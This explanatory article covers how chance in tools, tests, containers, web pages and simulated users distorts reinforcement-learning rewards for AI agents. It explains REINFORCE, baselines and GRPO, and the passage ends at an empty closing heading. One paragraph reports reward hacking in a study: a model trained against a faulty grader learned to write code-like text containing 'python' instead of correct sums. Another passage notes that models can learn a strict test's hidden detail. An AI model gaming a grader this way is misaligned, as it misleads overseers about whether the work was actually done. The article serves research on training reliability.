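# Separating skill from luck when AI agents learn in unpredictable environments

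## How an agent's run is scored and where chance enters

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. AI developers use it to train agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools, running code or reading web pages. An agent often gets a single score at the end of the task, and that score depends partly on chance. For example, a web service may be temporarily down, or a software test may fail on correct code. Because the training procedure uses only the score, luck can cause it to make poor decisions more likely or good ones less likely.

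Researchers treat this as part of the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which decisions in a long sequence produced the outcome. Marvin Minsky raised it in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that it remains hard because most decision problems give late, noisy feedback, which makes a lucky outcome look much like one that good decisions caused.

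### The run and its reward

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, which is at first the task itself and later the output of a tool or the text of a page. It produces an action, such as a tool call or a final answer, and the environment returns the next observation. "Environment" here covers everything outside the model: tools, files, websites, simulated users and the grader that scores the result. One complete attempt is a run, which the technical literature also calls a trajectory, an episode or a rollout. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as

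τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ)

where o₀ is the task, each a is an output of the model and each later o is the environment's response. Runs can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns, each with a call to the model and an interaction with the environment.

The model's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on everything that has happened so far in the run, and the software samples from those probabilities. The same model will therefore usually act differently when it repeats a task.

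When the run ends, the grader returns the terminal reward R, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. In Ren and colleagues' setting, the last token of the run gets R and every earlier token gets a reward of zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to maximise the expected reward J(θ) = E[R], the average over everything the model might do and every way the environment might respond.

### The booking example

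For example, suppose an agent has to book a hotel room through a booking tool, and it picks one of two methods with probability 1/2 each. With the careful method, the agent checks whether the booking went through and tries another route if it did not. With the hasty method, it sends one request and declares the job done. The tool works half the time, whichever method the agent picks, and the agent cannot see whether the tool is working when it chooses.

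Careful always succeeds, but hasty succeeds only when the tool is healthy. The expected reward is therefore 1 for careful, 0.5 for hasty and 0.75 overall.

Anyone who knew these probabilities would immediately make the careful method more likely. But the training procedure has only the runs and their rewards. One in three successes is a hasty run in which the tool happened to be working, and it gets a reward of 1, the same as a careful run.

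### From reward to update

The common training methods descend from REINFORCE, an estimator that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It moves the parameters in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[(R − b) · S], with S = ∇ log π(a)

The score S is the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, which is the direction in which to move the parameters θ to make those actions more likely. The baseline b is a reference value that the training procedure subtracts from the reward. Training makes a run's actions more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. For a run of many steps, S is a sum over the tokens that the model wrote. Sakib (2026) points out in *Luck Is Not Skill* that this sum excludes text returned by a tool, because the tool's behaviour does not depend on θ.

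Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action. The proof takes two lines:

E[b · S] = b · Σ π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = b · Σ ∇π(a)

= b · ∇ Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

The first line uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π, and the second uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. The argument still holds if b depends on other things, such as the task, the rewards of other runs, or even random events in the environment, as long as the agent's action did not influence them.

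The baseline changes the noise in the update but leaves its average the same. Suppose the booking agent has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of choosing careful. At even odds the score is +1/2 for a careful run and −1/2 for a hasty one. Without a baseline, the two careful cases (healthy tool and faulty tool) each contribute +0.5 to the update, a hasty success contributes −0.5 and a hasty failure contributes 0. The average is +0.125, which correctly favours careful. With a baseline of 0.75, the contributions become +0.125, +0.125, −0.125 and +0.375. The average is still +0.125, but the variance falls from 0.172 to 0.031, a factor of 5.5. A hasty success still shifts the agent towards hasty, which is the wrong direction, but by a quarter as much.

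The value 0.75 is no accident: it is what the policy earns on average from this situation. With that baseline, R − b becomes an estimate of the advantage, which Ren and colleagues define in the standard way as

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

where h is the history of the run so far, V(h) is the expected reward from that point under the current policy, and Q(h, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a there and then continues as usual. In the booking example the advantage is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 for careful and 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 for hasty.

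### Scoring runs against one another

In practice nobody knows V, so the baseline has to be estimated. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual method for language models, trains a separate value model to predict V, typically one about as large as the policy. Running the same task several times and comparing each run with the others takes less compute.

The leave-one-out baseline does this in its simplest form. For a group of G runs of one task, run i receives

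Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used this estimator, which they credit to Kool and colleagues (2019), to train language models on human preferences. Each run's baseline excludes that run's own reward, so the two-line proof applies and the estimate is "exactly unbiased", as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts it.

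Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses the mean and the standard deviation of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Every token of run i then receives the same value Aᵢ. This is group-relative training in its best-known form.

For example, a group of four booking runs, one for each combination of method and tool state, might earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The leave-one-out advantages are +1/3 for each success and −1 for the failure. Subtracting the group mean alone gives +0.25 and −0.75. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for any group of G runs, the two versions differ only by a factor of G/(G − 1), here 4/3, which a change of step size absorbs. Dividing the mean-subtracted values by the standard deviation, about 0.43 here, gives the GRPO values of +0.58 and −1.73. In all three versions,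 the hasty success gets the same credit as the careful ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes more problems than subtracting the mean. When nearly all runs of a task succeed, or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and identifies another bias in GRPO's division by output length. Its corrected version, Dr. GRPO, omits both divisions. The proof above does not cover division by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation depends on the run's own reward. If all runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

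### Two sources of chance

When a language model answers a mathematics question, nearly all the chance in its reward comes from its own sampling. An agent that uses tools also faces chance from its environment. Sakib separates the two sources by writing the reward as a function R(ω, ξ) of two independent random draws. The draw ξ determines the model's sampling. The draw ω, called the environment schedule, is one complete draw of the random events outside the agent, such as which tool calls fail, which pages come back out of date, and whether the grader makes an error.

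The schedule is exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions do not influence the draw, but they do influence its consequences. A broken tool does not affect an agent that never calls it, and the same fault can make one run fail while another needs only a single retry. Sakib defines the luck share as the fraction of the variance in reward that the schedule explains by itself. He warns against reading all of the remaining variance as skill, because it includes the interaction between fault and response.

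A sharper definition of skill comes from Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, who start from a lottery. Two people buy tickets, each with their own favourite numbers, and one of them wins. The winner's choice of numbers did lead to the prize. Yet the expected prize was the same for both tickets, so the choice deserves no credit. Pan and Schölkopf turn this into an equation by treating the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, whose moves have advantages too. For a run with only a terminal reward and no discounting of later rewards, it reads

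R = V + Σ A + Σ B

Here V is the expected reward at the start of the run, each A is the advantage of one of the agent's actions, and each B is how much the environment's response to an action raised or lowered the expected reward, compared with the average response to that action. The A terms are skill and the B terms are luck. For the booking agent, V is 0.75, and the values for the four equally likely cases are as follows.

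| Method | Tool | Reward | Reward minus 0.75 | Skill (A) | Luck (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | healthy | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Careful | faulty | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Hasty | healthy | 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Hasty | faulty | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.50 |

Skill here means an action's effect on expected reward, regardless of how a particular run turns out. So the hasty choice has the same negative value in both of its rows. But the training procedure receives only the reward column, where the first three rows are identical.

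The second row shows that coping with a fault counts as skill. The careful run met a faulty tool by luck, but the agent itself checked the booking and took another route. An agent that learns to retry after a timeout has therefore improved, even though no agent can choose whether the timeout occurs. Removing every fault from training would remove this bad luck, but it would also keep the agent from learning how to respond to faults.

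### How far averaging helps

Noise that leaves the average update correct cancels out over enough runs. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. In the booking example, the average update is two standard errors from zero after 8 runs with the baseline of 0.75, and after 44 runs without a baseline. These counts are low because the tool fails half the time and the two methods differ enormously. Learning small differences in skill takes many runs when faults are rare. If the tool failed in one run out of twenty, and the baseline rose to match, the same confidence would take 152 runs.

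Variance may matter more for agents that use live tools than it has for language models trained on human preferences. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B models on human preferences with different values of a parameter that trades variance against bias, and the value with the most variance and the least bias earned the highest reward. Their explanation depends on the stability of preference training, where a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and no outside environment adds randomness. In a highly stochastic environment, they write, accepting some bias for less variance is "a worthy trade-off". Agents that use live tools are much closer to that case.

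Agent runs also take more computing resources to generate than text. *BunshinRL* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for agent training, notes that training requires executing the environment as well as the model. The context of a software-engineering run often grows to tens of thousands of tokens, according to *WAR* (2026), a paper on scheduling these workloads. Where training waits for a whole batch to finish, a few long runs can leave many machines idle. Group-relative training adds to the demand because collecting eight runs per task takes eight times the resources of collecting one, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes in its cost model. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each mathematics question, but limited each output to 1,024 tokens. Sakib trained a small agent with 2 billion parameters in a simulated back office,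 and even with 8 runs per task, one 100-step training used 19,200 runs.

Some noise does not average out correctly however many runs there are. Consider a grader that wrongly passes failed runs at a rate ρ⁺ and wrongly fails successful ones at a rate ρ⁻. If these errors strike at random, then, as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out in their review of 58 studies, the expected reward given the true outcome r is

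ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ (an error statistic, unrelated to the objective J(θ)). If both error rates are 10 per cent, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks by a fifth. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts slower learning while J is positive and unlearning once it turns negative. In practice, training can fail even while J is positive. Llama-3.1-8B, one model that Gupta and Joshi cite, collapsed when 30 per cent of its rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4.

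Grading errors that depend on what the agent does are worse than random ones, and they are not strictly luck, because the agent can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers with a deliberately faulty grader. Random errors at moderate rates mostly delayed learning. When the grader instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as its supposed output, and its true success rate fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a clean grader. Extra runs do not fix this kind of error, because each run repeats it.

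## Randomness in tools, tests, machines and web pages

The events in an environment schedule can differ in how long they last and what causes them. A timeout lasts a few seconds, while a software update can break a tool until someone repairs it. Some events are partly caused by the agent. For example, a website may block an agent for sending too many requests.

A fault's effect on group-relative training depends on how long the fault lasts. Suppose four booking runs, two careful and two hasty, start at the same moment. If the tool is down for an hour, all four runs encounter the same fault. Both careful runs get around it and both hasty runs fail, so comparing the runs assigns credit correctly. If the tool fails at random on each request, one hasty run may succeed and the other fail, although the agent did the same thing in both. Short faults therefore cause more of the luck within a group.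 If no action can get around a long fault, every run in the group gets a reward of 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update.

Faults that the agent can influence can bias the leave-one-out baseline, which is the average reward of the other runs. The baseline is unbiased only if a run's actions do not affect the other runs' rewards, and parallel runs that share a rate limit break this condition. If one run floods a service with requests, the others fail more often, so their average reward falls and flooding looks better than it is. Extra groups of runs do not remove this error.

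| Source | What happens | Usual duration | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout or dropped connection | A request gets no answer | One call | Retry |
| Rate limit | A service refuses requests above a quota | Seconds or minutes | Wait, or send fewer requests |
| Outage | A service stops working | Many calls, often many runs | Use another route |
| Stale read | A cache returns old data | Until the cache refreshes | Check a second source |
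| Truncated result | Part of the data is missing | One call, or every call if a size limit causes it | Ask for smaller pieces |
| Flaky test | Timing, order or the network changes a verdict | One execution | Little, if the test is hidden |
| Memory kill | The system stops a process that uses too much memory | Often the rest of the run | Use less memory |
| Heavy load | Slow responses push a run past a time limit | Minutes or hours | Choose faster methods |
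| Changed page content | A price, stock level or correct answer changes | Hours to permanent | Nothing |
| Advertisement or A/B test | Visitors see different versions of a page | One page load or browser session | Close pop-ups, adapt to the layout |
| Bot check | A site refuses automated visitors | Weeks or months | Send fewer requests |

### Tools

Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and outside software. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. They call a fault permanent if it recurs on every call until someone intervenes, transient if it soon disappears by itself, and intermittent if it comes and goes in bursts. Of the 13,824 faults they could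 classify this way, 91.3 per cent were permanent, 8.0 per cent intermittent and under 1 per cent transient.

Those shares do not measure how often tool calls fail. People are more likely to report a tool that is always broken than a timeout that went away on the second attempt, and Iannillo and colleagues warn that their source over-represents persistent faults. Transient faults probably make up a much larger share of the faults an agent meets.

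In the same data, about 71 per cent of the faults produced an explicit error message, and 10 per cent delayed the answer or stopped it from arriving. In the other 19 per cent, the tool returned wrong or malformed content without an error message. An agent that receives an error can try again, but it has little reason to check a stale price or a shortened list that looks like a normal result.

Iannillo and colleagues then injected this mix of faults into 25 tasks, using two open-weight models and three agent frameworks. The average task-completion score, assigned by another language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, although the agents still finished more than nine in ten runs. Most of the injected faults were permanent, so this was a stress test rather than an estimate of normal conditions. Of the 450 runs in the fault condition, 55 had no fault, at least 17 of them because the agent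 never called a tool.

Retrying can remove much of the luck caused by short faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) simulated services for scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. It treats timeouts, connection resets and temporary rate limits as faults that a retry can overcome, and an account suspension as one that it cannot. When roughly 15 to 20 per cent of calls failed, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, with an average of 1.2 extra tool calls per fault. An agent that also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The counts are small and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old, but the results show that the amount of luck depends on the policy as well as the tools. If the booking agent always used the careful method, it would earn a reward of 1 on every run, and the tool's faults would add no variance.

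The service that runs the model can also fail, and then the agent has no chance to respond. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, encountered rate-limit errors, timeouts and empty or cut-off responses when it compared companies that host the same open models. It retried each question up to three times and then scored any remaining error as a failure. A training system that did the same would penalise the model for a run it never had the chance to finish.

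### Tests

A coding agent's reward usually comes from software tests. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real issues in open-source projects, a solution succeeds only if the tests for the requested change pass and the tests that passed before still pass. One flaky test can make a correct solution count as a failure.

Many flaky tests pass only if a program returns items in a particular order, though nothing guarantees that order. Others depend on data an earlier test left behind, the computer's time zone, or which of two processes finishes first. Tests can also depend on an outside website, the machine's resources, or the package versions the installer selects. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (Berndt, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) lists how developers repaired flaky tests in a collection of Java and Python projects. Resetting leftover data accounted for 98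 repairs and changing a data structure for 77. Only 3 repairs added a pause, for instance to stop two processes from racing. Because these counts include only repairs, they may favour causes that are easy to find and fix.

The second collection that Berndt and colleagues used contains 8,574 tests from 97 Java projects. Over 100 executions, 280 of the tests (3.3 per cent) both passed and failed at least once. This check would often miss rarer flakiness. A test that wrongly fails once in 200 executions on average has only a 39 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100.

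Small error rates add up when every test must pass. Suppose a correct solution must pass 200 tests, each of which fails at random once in a thousand runs. If the failures are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one test fails and the agent gets a reward of 0 for correct work.

Reading a test's code does not reliably show whether the test is flaky. Berndt and colleagues gave three language models only the test code, and even the best combination of model and prompt did little better than guessing. Their own review of 50 flaky tests supported the same conclusion. The cause may lie outside the test, such as in a helper function that changes shared data. Running the test repeatedly is more reliable but takes more computing time.

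### Tests that are always wrong

Some tests reject a correct solution every time. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher then made the final judgement, marking 200 (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) as broken. A separate review, in which five software engineers examined each flagged task, identified 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation to use it.

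One of the main faults was overly strict tests, which enforce details that the task description never mentions. For instance, a hidden test might require a function name that the agent had no way of knowing, so a correct solution that uses another name fails every time the test runs.

Repeating a test does not correct systematic error, such as when a test is so strict that it rejects a correct solution every time. Repetition does reduce random error. If a flaky test wrongly rejects a correct solution 10 per cent of the time, a majority vote over three independent runs wrongly rejects it 2.8 per cent of the time.

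During training, a strict test consistently rewards solutions that happen to match its hidden detail, so the model can learn to guess that detail. The audit also found tests that check too little and so consistently reward incomplete fixes. Someone has to correct each faulty test or remove its task.

### Machines

Coding agents usually work inside a container, an isolated software environment with a limited share of a computer's memory and processing power. The container may stop because the agent chose a wasteful method, or because of a brief spike in memory use that would have done no harm on a larger machine.

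Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much these limits matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic's system had been stopping containers as soon as they exceeded the resources specified for a task, and as many as 6 per cent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task. Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification (1x) to no cap.

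| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | +6 percentage points (p < 0.01) |

In Anthropic's tests, raising the limit from 1x to 3x removed nearly two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without a statistically significant change in success. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while exploring and was not on its way to a correct solution. Anthropic says it saw this in its data but gives no count. The statistical test also does not rule out a small benefit, since scores in this range varied by just under 2 points.

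If the explanation is right, the crash rate overstates how much luck affects the reward, because a run that would have failed gets 0 whether or not it crashes.

Above 3x, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests. In one statistical task, some models began by installing a standard set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics themselves using only the standard library, which takes far less memory. An agent can learn to make that choice, so running out of memory in this way is partly a matter of skill.

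The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems and ran each one 10 times at each setting. The success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline.

Load on shared machines is harder to measure. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but did not quantify the effect. Agents can also create the load themselves. In *Back to Basics: A Skill-Centric Approach to Generalist Web Agents*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ran at most 24 browsers at once on each server because with more, calls to the model timed out and runs ended early.

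Hardware can cause a model to take different actions when a run is repeated with the same settings. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that a model's output can vary between runs at a fixed sampling temperature, because computations spread over many processors do not always give identical results.

### Grading the same work again

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines how much tests and machines change the verdict on an agent's work when the work stays the same. It uses the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code and compares the versions by their test results. The archive contains the patches (sets of code changes) that different versions wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for quality.

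In the second of two studies, Ding and colleagues re-ran 1,929 archived evaluations, each pairing an agent version with a task. They tested each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor, for 11,574 executions in all. Only two evaluations gave mixed verdicts with four processors. Those two, both from the same task, were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed with a quarter of a processor. Heavy processor load therefore made almost no difference here.

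More often, all six new executions contradicted the archived verdict, which happened in 23 evaluations (1.2 per cent). Nine of the 23 involved tests that fetch an outside web address, which the isolated containers could not reach. Another seven followed a revision of the official list of required tests. The last seven came from one task in Django, a Python web framework, and Ding and colleagues could not explain them.

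The Django cases show that repeating a test on one machine can give consistent results without revealing that they depend on the machine. All 42 executions passed on the original machine. When the team repeated the study on a second machine, all 42 failed with database errors, as the archived runs had.

Similar differences appeared when Ding and colleagues ran the same patches in rebuilt container images (saved copies of the software environment), and 16 majority verdicts (0.83 per cent) changed. Eight of these came from Astropy, an astronomy library. Those patches failed every time in the old images and passed every time in the new ones. The two sets of images used different versions of the test runner, but the experiment did not establish that this caused the change.

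None of these differences changed which agent version solved the most tasks. The winner had solved 100 of 200 and the runner-up 87, so at least 13 verdicts would have had to change to reverse their order. This suggests that large differences between agents are reliable, but the study did not test a close decision, and all the re-executed evaluations came from only three software projects.

Repeating the whole run usually gives a much larger spread, because the model chooses its actions again and the tools respond again. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* points out that two runs of the same web agent can have nearly the same overall success rate but different results on many individual tasks. Gupta cites earlier results in which agents that succeeded on 60 per cent of single attempts reached only 25 per cent when they had to succeed several times in a row. These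 tasks differ from those in the archive, so the figures are not directly comparable. But for coding tasks with well-checked tests, most of the randomness probably arises while the agent is working, before the final grading.

### Web pages

Agents that use live websites work in less stable conditions, because a site's owner can change a page at any time. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12 per cent of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, expired within a year. *WebFovea* (2026) reports on 100 public tasks on live sites. In 13, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, and in another 16, the site was unreachable from the researchers' network. A correct answer to an outdated task gets a reward of 0 every time, just as it would from an overly strict test.

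A web page's content can also change within minutes. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark that uses a language model to judge agents' runs on live sites, warns that a page may change after the agent visits it and before the judge checks it. An agent could report the correct price of a product and be marked as failing because the shop changed the price before the judge looked.

Blocking lasts longer and affects some sites far more than others. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested agents on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. They removed 107 tasks: 48 that earlier evaluators had treated as impossible, 43 on a dictionary site that blocked their network and 16 with outdated text. In two earlier trials, 93 per cent of runs on the dictionary site had ended with the agent reporting a bot check, compared with at most 2.4 per cent on any other site. The same agent had a success rate of 60.3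 per cent on the full set and 69.2 per cent on the reduced one. The judge had accepted 17 of that agent's answers to the removed tasks, so not all of those tasks were impossible.

Evaluators disagree about which tasks to remove. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes one team that excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another team made tasks easier, for example by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

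A block can persist through a whole training run. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared repeated automated visits to websites and found that the share of sites denying access to their front page changed by at most 1.6 percentage points over two weeks and rose by 3.8 points over three months. Retrying a few minutes later will therefore rarely help, and may make blocking worse. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that bot checks became more common as the number of requests from one internet address increased. On a second benchmark, they ran only one agent at a time on each site and waited two minutes between runs. Group-relative training, by contrast, can send many runs of the same task to the same site at once.

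Page-loading faults are shorter, and a capable agent can often overcome them. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between the agent and the website that could delay pages, return server errors or hold back the code that makes buttons work. Success rates dropped significantly on three benchmarks. A person would normally refresh the page, and the researchers also tested telling agents to do so. Some evaluators instead handle such faults outside the agent. *Fara-7B* (2025), which introduces a small model for using computers, reports restarting the task in a new browser session when a connection drops or a page times out, but never repeating a run that the agent completed with a wrong answer.

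The live-web counts above cover outdated tasks and blocked sites, but they do not separately count advertisements, changes in stock or A/B tests, in which a site shows different versions of a page to different visitors. These can vary even between two runs that start at the same moment. In one booking run, a button may confirm the reservation immediately, while in another the site adds a confirmation page. If the agent stops after one click in both runs, only the first succeeds, and the reward does not record that the pages differed.

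## Randomness in simulated users

Many agents have to talk to customers. Hiring people to play those customers in thousands of training runs would be slow and expensive, so developers usually use a second language model instead. The simulated customer is part of the agent's environment, and like a faulty tool, it can make good work fail or let careless work succeed.

### How a simulated customer works

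*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes τ-bench, a widely used benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, the agent talks with a second model that plays the customer. The second model receives hidden instructions that say who the customer is, what they know and what they want. The agent sees only the customer's messages, the company's policy and tools for reading and changing a database.

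A program then grades the run by comparing the final database with the one correct final state and searching the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Neither check covers what the customer said. If the booking agent's customer is supposed to want a room for 3 May but asks for 4 May, an agent that books 4 May as asked gets a reward of 0.

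*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms domain in which the simulated customer also has tools. If the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the model playing the customer has to call a tool that changes the settings of a simulated phone. Developers also train agents with simulated customers. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) gives the example of MUA-RL, a 2025 method that puts one inside the reinforcement learning loop.

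The simulated customer can change the outcome in several ways.

| Fault | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong details | The customer claims to have turned off airplane mode but has not | The agent works from false information |
| Drifting goal | The customer accepts a refund when the instructions require an exchange | The final database is wrong |
| Early disclosure | The customer gives a name and phone number before the agent asks | The agent can skip a step |
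| Early ending | The customer leaves before the agent has finished | Required changes never happen |
| Favouring one agent | The customer responds better to one model's way of writing | Comparisons between agents become unfair |

There is little evidence so far on favouritism. Seshadri and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent, which succeeded on 67.8 per cent of retail tasks when GPT-4o also played the customer and on 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did. That difference is well within the variation between runs. A test of favouritism would also need at least two agents.

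### How often simulators make mistakes

Barres and colleagues sampled conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and had two annotators review each one. The annotators called a customer's error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and benign if it did not. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) used similar categories for a new banking domain, sampling two conversations per task from different agents.

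| Domain | Conversations | With critical errors | With benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| Telecoms | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |
| Banking | 194 | 4 (2%) | Not given |

The retail total of 50 is inferred from the percentages. According to the caption of Barres and colleagues' table, telecoms had no critical errors, but the table and the paper's text give 6 per cent.

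Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecoms rate to the customer's tools. A simulated phone has a definite state, so the model playing the customer does not have to invent what is on the screen. In banking, task authors wrote rules for the customer's important decisions, such as revealing that a lost card has turned up once the agent has frozen all three cards. Shi and colleagues also used a newer model, GPT-5.2, as the customer. Either change could explain the low banking rate, but nobody has tested them separately. The difference between telecoms and banking could also be chance, since it is based on seven errors in total.

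When an agent is good, even a low rate of simulator errors can account for many of its failures. GPT-4.1 failed about 26 per cent of retail tasks, so critical errors by the simulated customer in 12 per cent of conversations would explain nearly half of its failures. In banking, where the best agent failed about three-quarters of the tasks, simulated customer errors would explain only about 3 per cent of failures. As agents improve, simulator errors will make up a larger share of the remaining failures unless simulators improve too.

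The measured error rate depends as much on the definition of an error as on the domain. Jain and Sandhu used a language model to check each customer against a list of requirements, and counted a conversation as faulty if the customer broke any of them. By this measure, telecoms was the worst domain, with faults in about 45 per cent of conversations on average across seven simulators, compared with 22 per cent in airline and 18 per cent in retail. Many of these faults did not lower the reward. In 40 per cent of all telecoms conversations, the customer broke a requirement and the agent still succeeded.

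### Effects on the reward

Jain and Sandhu kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over 375 tasks in four domains, the agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer to 0.796 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. The effect was largest in retail, where the reward ranged from 0.588 to 0.886.

Each simulator had only one run per task, so part of this spread is run-to-run noise. The number of tasks implies a standard error of up to about 0.02 for each mean. Noise alone cannot explain the full range of 0.152. Without GPT-5.4-mini, though, the range is 0.076, and six equally good simulators could spread over about 0.05 by chance. The data are therefore clear evidence that GPT-5.4-mini lowered the agent's reward, but weaker evidence of differences among the other six.

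The most common fault, in which the customer gave information too early, had little effect on the agent's success. Jain and Sandhu compared conversations with and without each type of fault, separately for each simulator and domain. When this fault occurred, the agent's success rate was only 0.04 lower on average, and it was slightly higher in the median comparison. When the customer strayed from the goal, the success rate was 0.52 lower on average.

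The figure of 0.52 probably overstates the damage the customer did. Giving up or accepting an inadequate result counts as straying from the goal, but a customer may do either because the agent has already failed.

Early disclosure can still affect what an agent learns. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average and asked fewer questions when the customer volunteered information. Training would reinforce these shorter runs just as strongly as runs in which the agent had to find out what it needed. Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent, so the size of this effect is unknown.

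Early disclosure by the simulated user would probably raise the reward much more on tasks where the hard part is knowing what to ask. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 such tasks, made by removing details from instructions or making the original request impossible. A GPT-5.5 agent completed 78.1 per cent of them when it had all the customer's information from the start, and 12.8 per cent when the customer refused to answer.

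In normal use, the customer in this benchmark has a fixed list of questions and answers. The model playing the customer checks whether the agent's question matches one on the list. If it does, the model gives the listed answer in its own words. Otherwise, it tells the agent to decide for itself. The agent scored 39.2, 41.8 or 44.5 per cent, depending on which of three models played the customer. The range was 5.3 percentage points, most of which could be run-to-run noise, compared with 15.2 in Jain and Sandhu's test.

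The fixed list is a likely reason for the smaller range, since it leaves the simulator few decisions to make. But the comparison is uneven, because Chen and colleagues tried only three simulators, all from OpenAI, while Jain and Sandhu tried seven from four developers, including one that did unusually badly. In a manual check, Chen and colleagues found that 4 of 312 replies (1.3 per cent) were wrong. This rate is per reply, so it is not comparable with the rates per conversation above. At this rate, about 6 per cent of conversations with five replies would contain an error.

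### Random variation and the gap from real people

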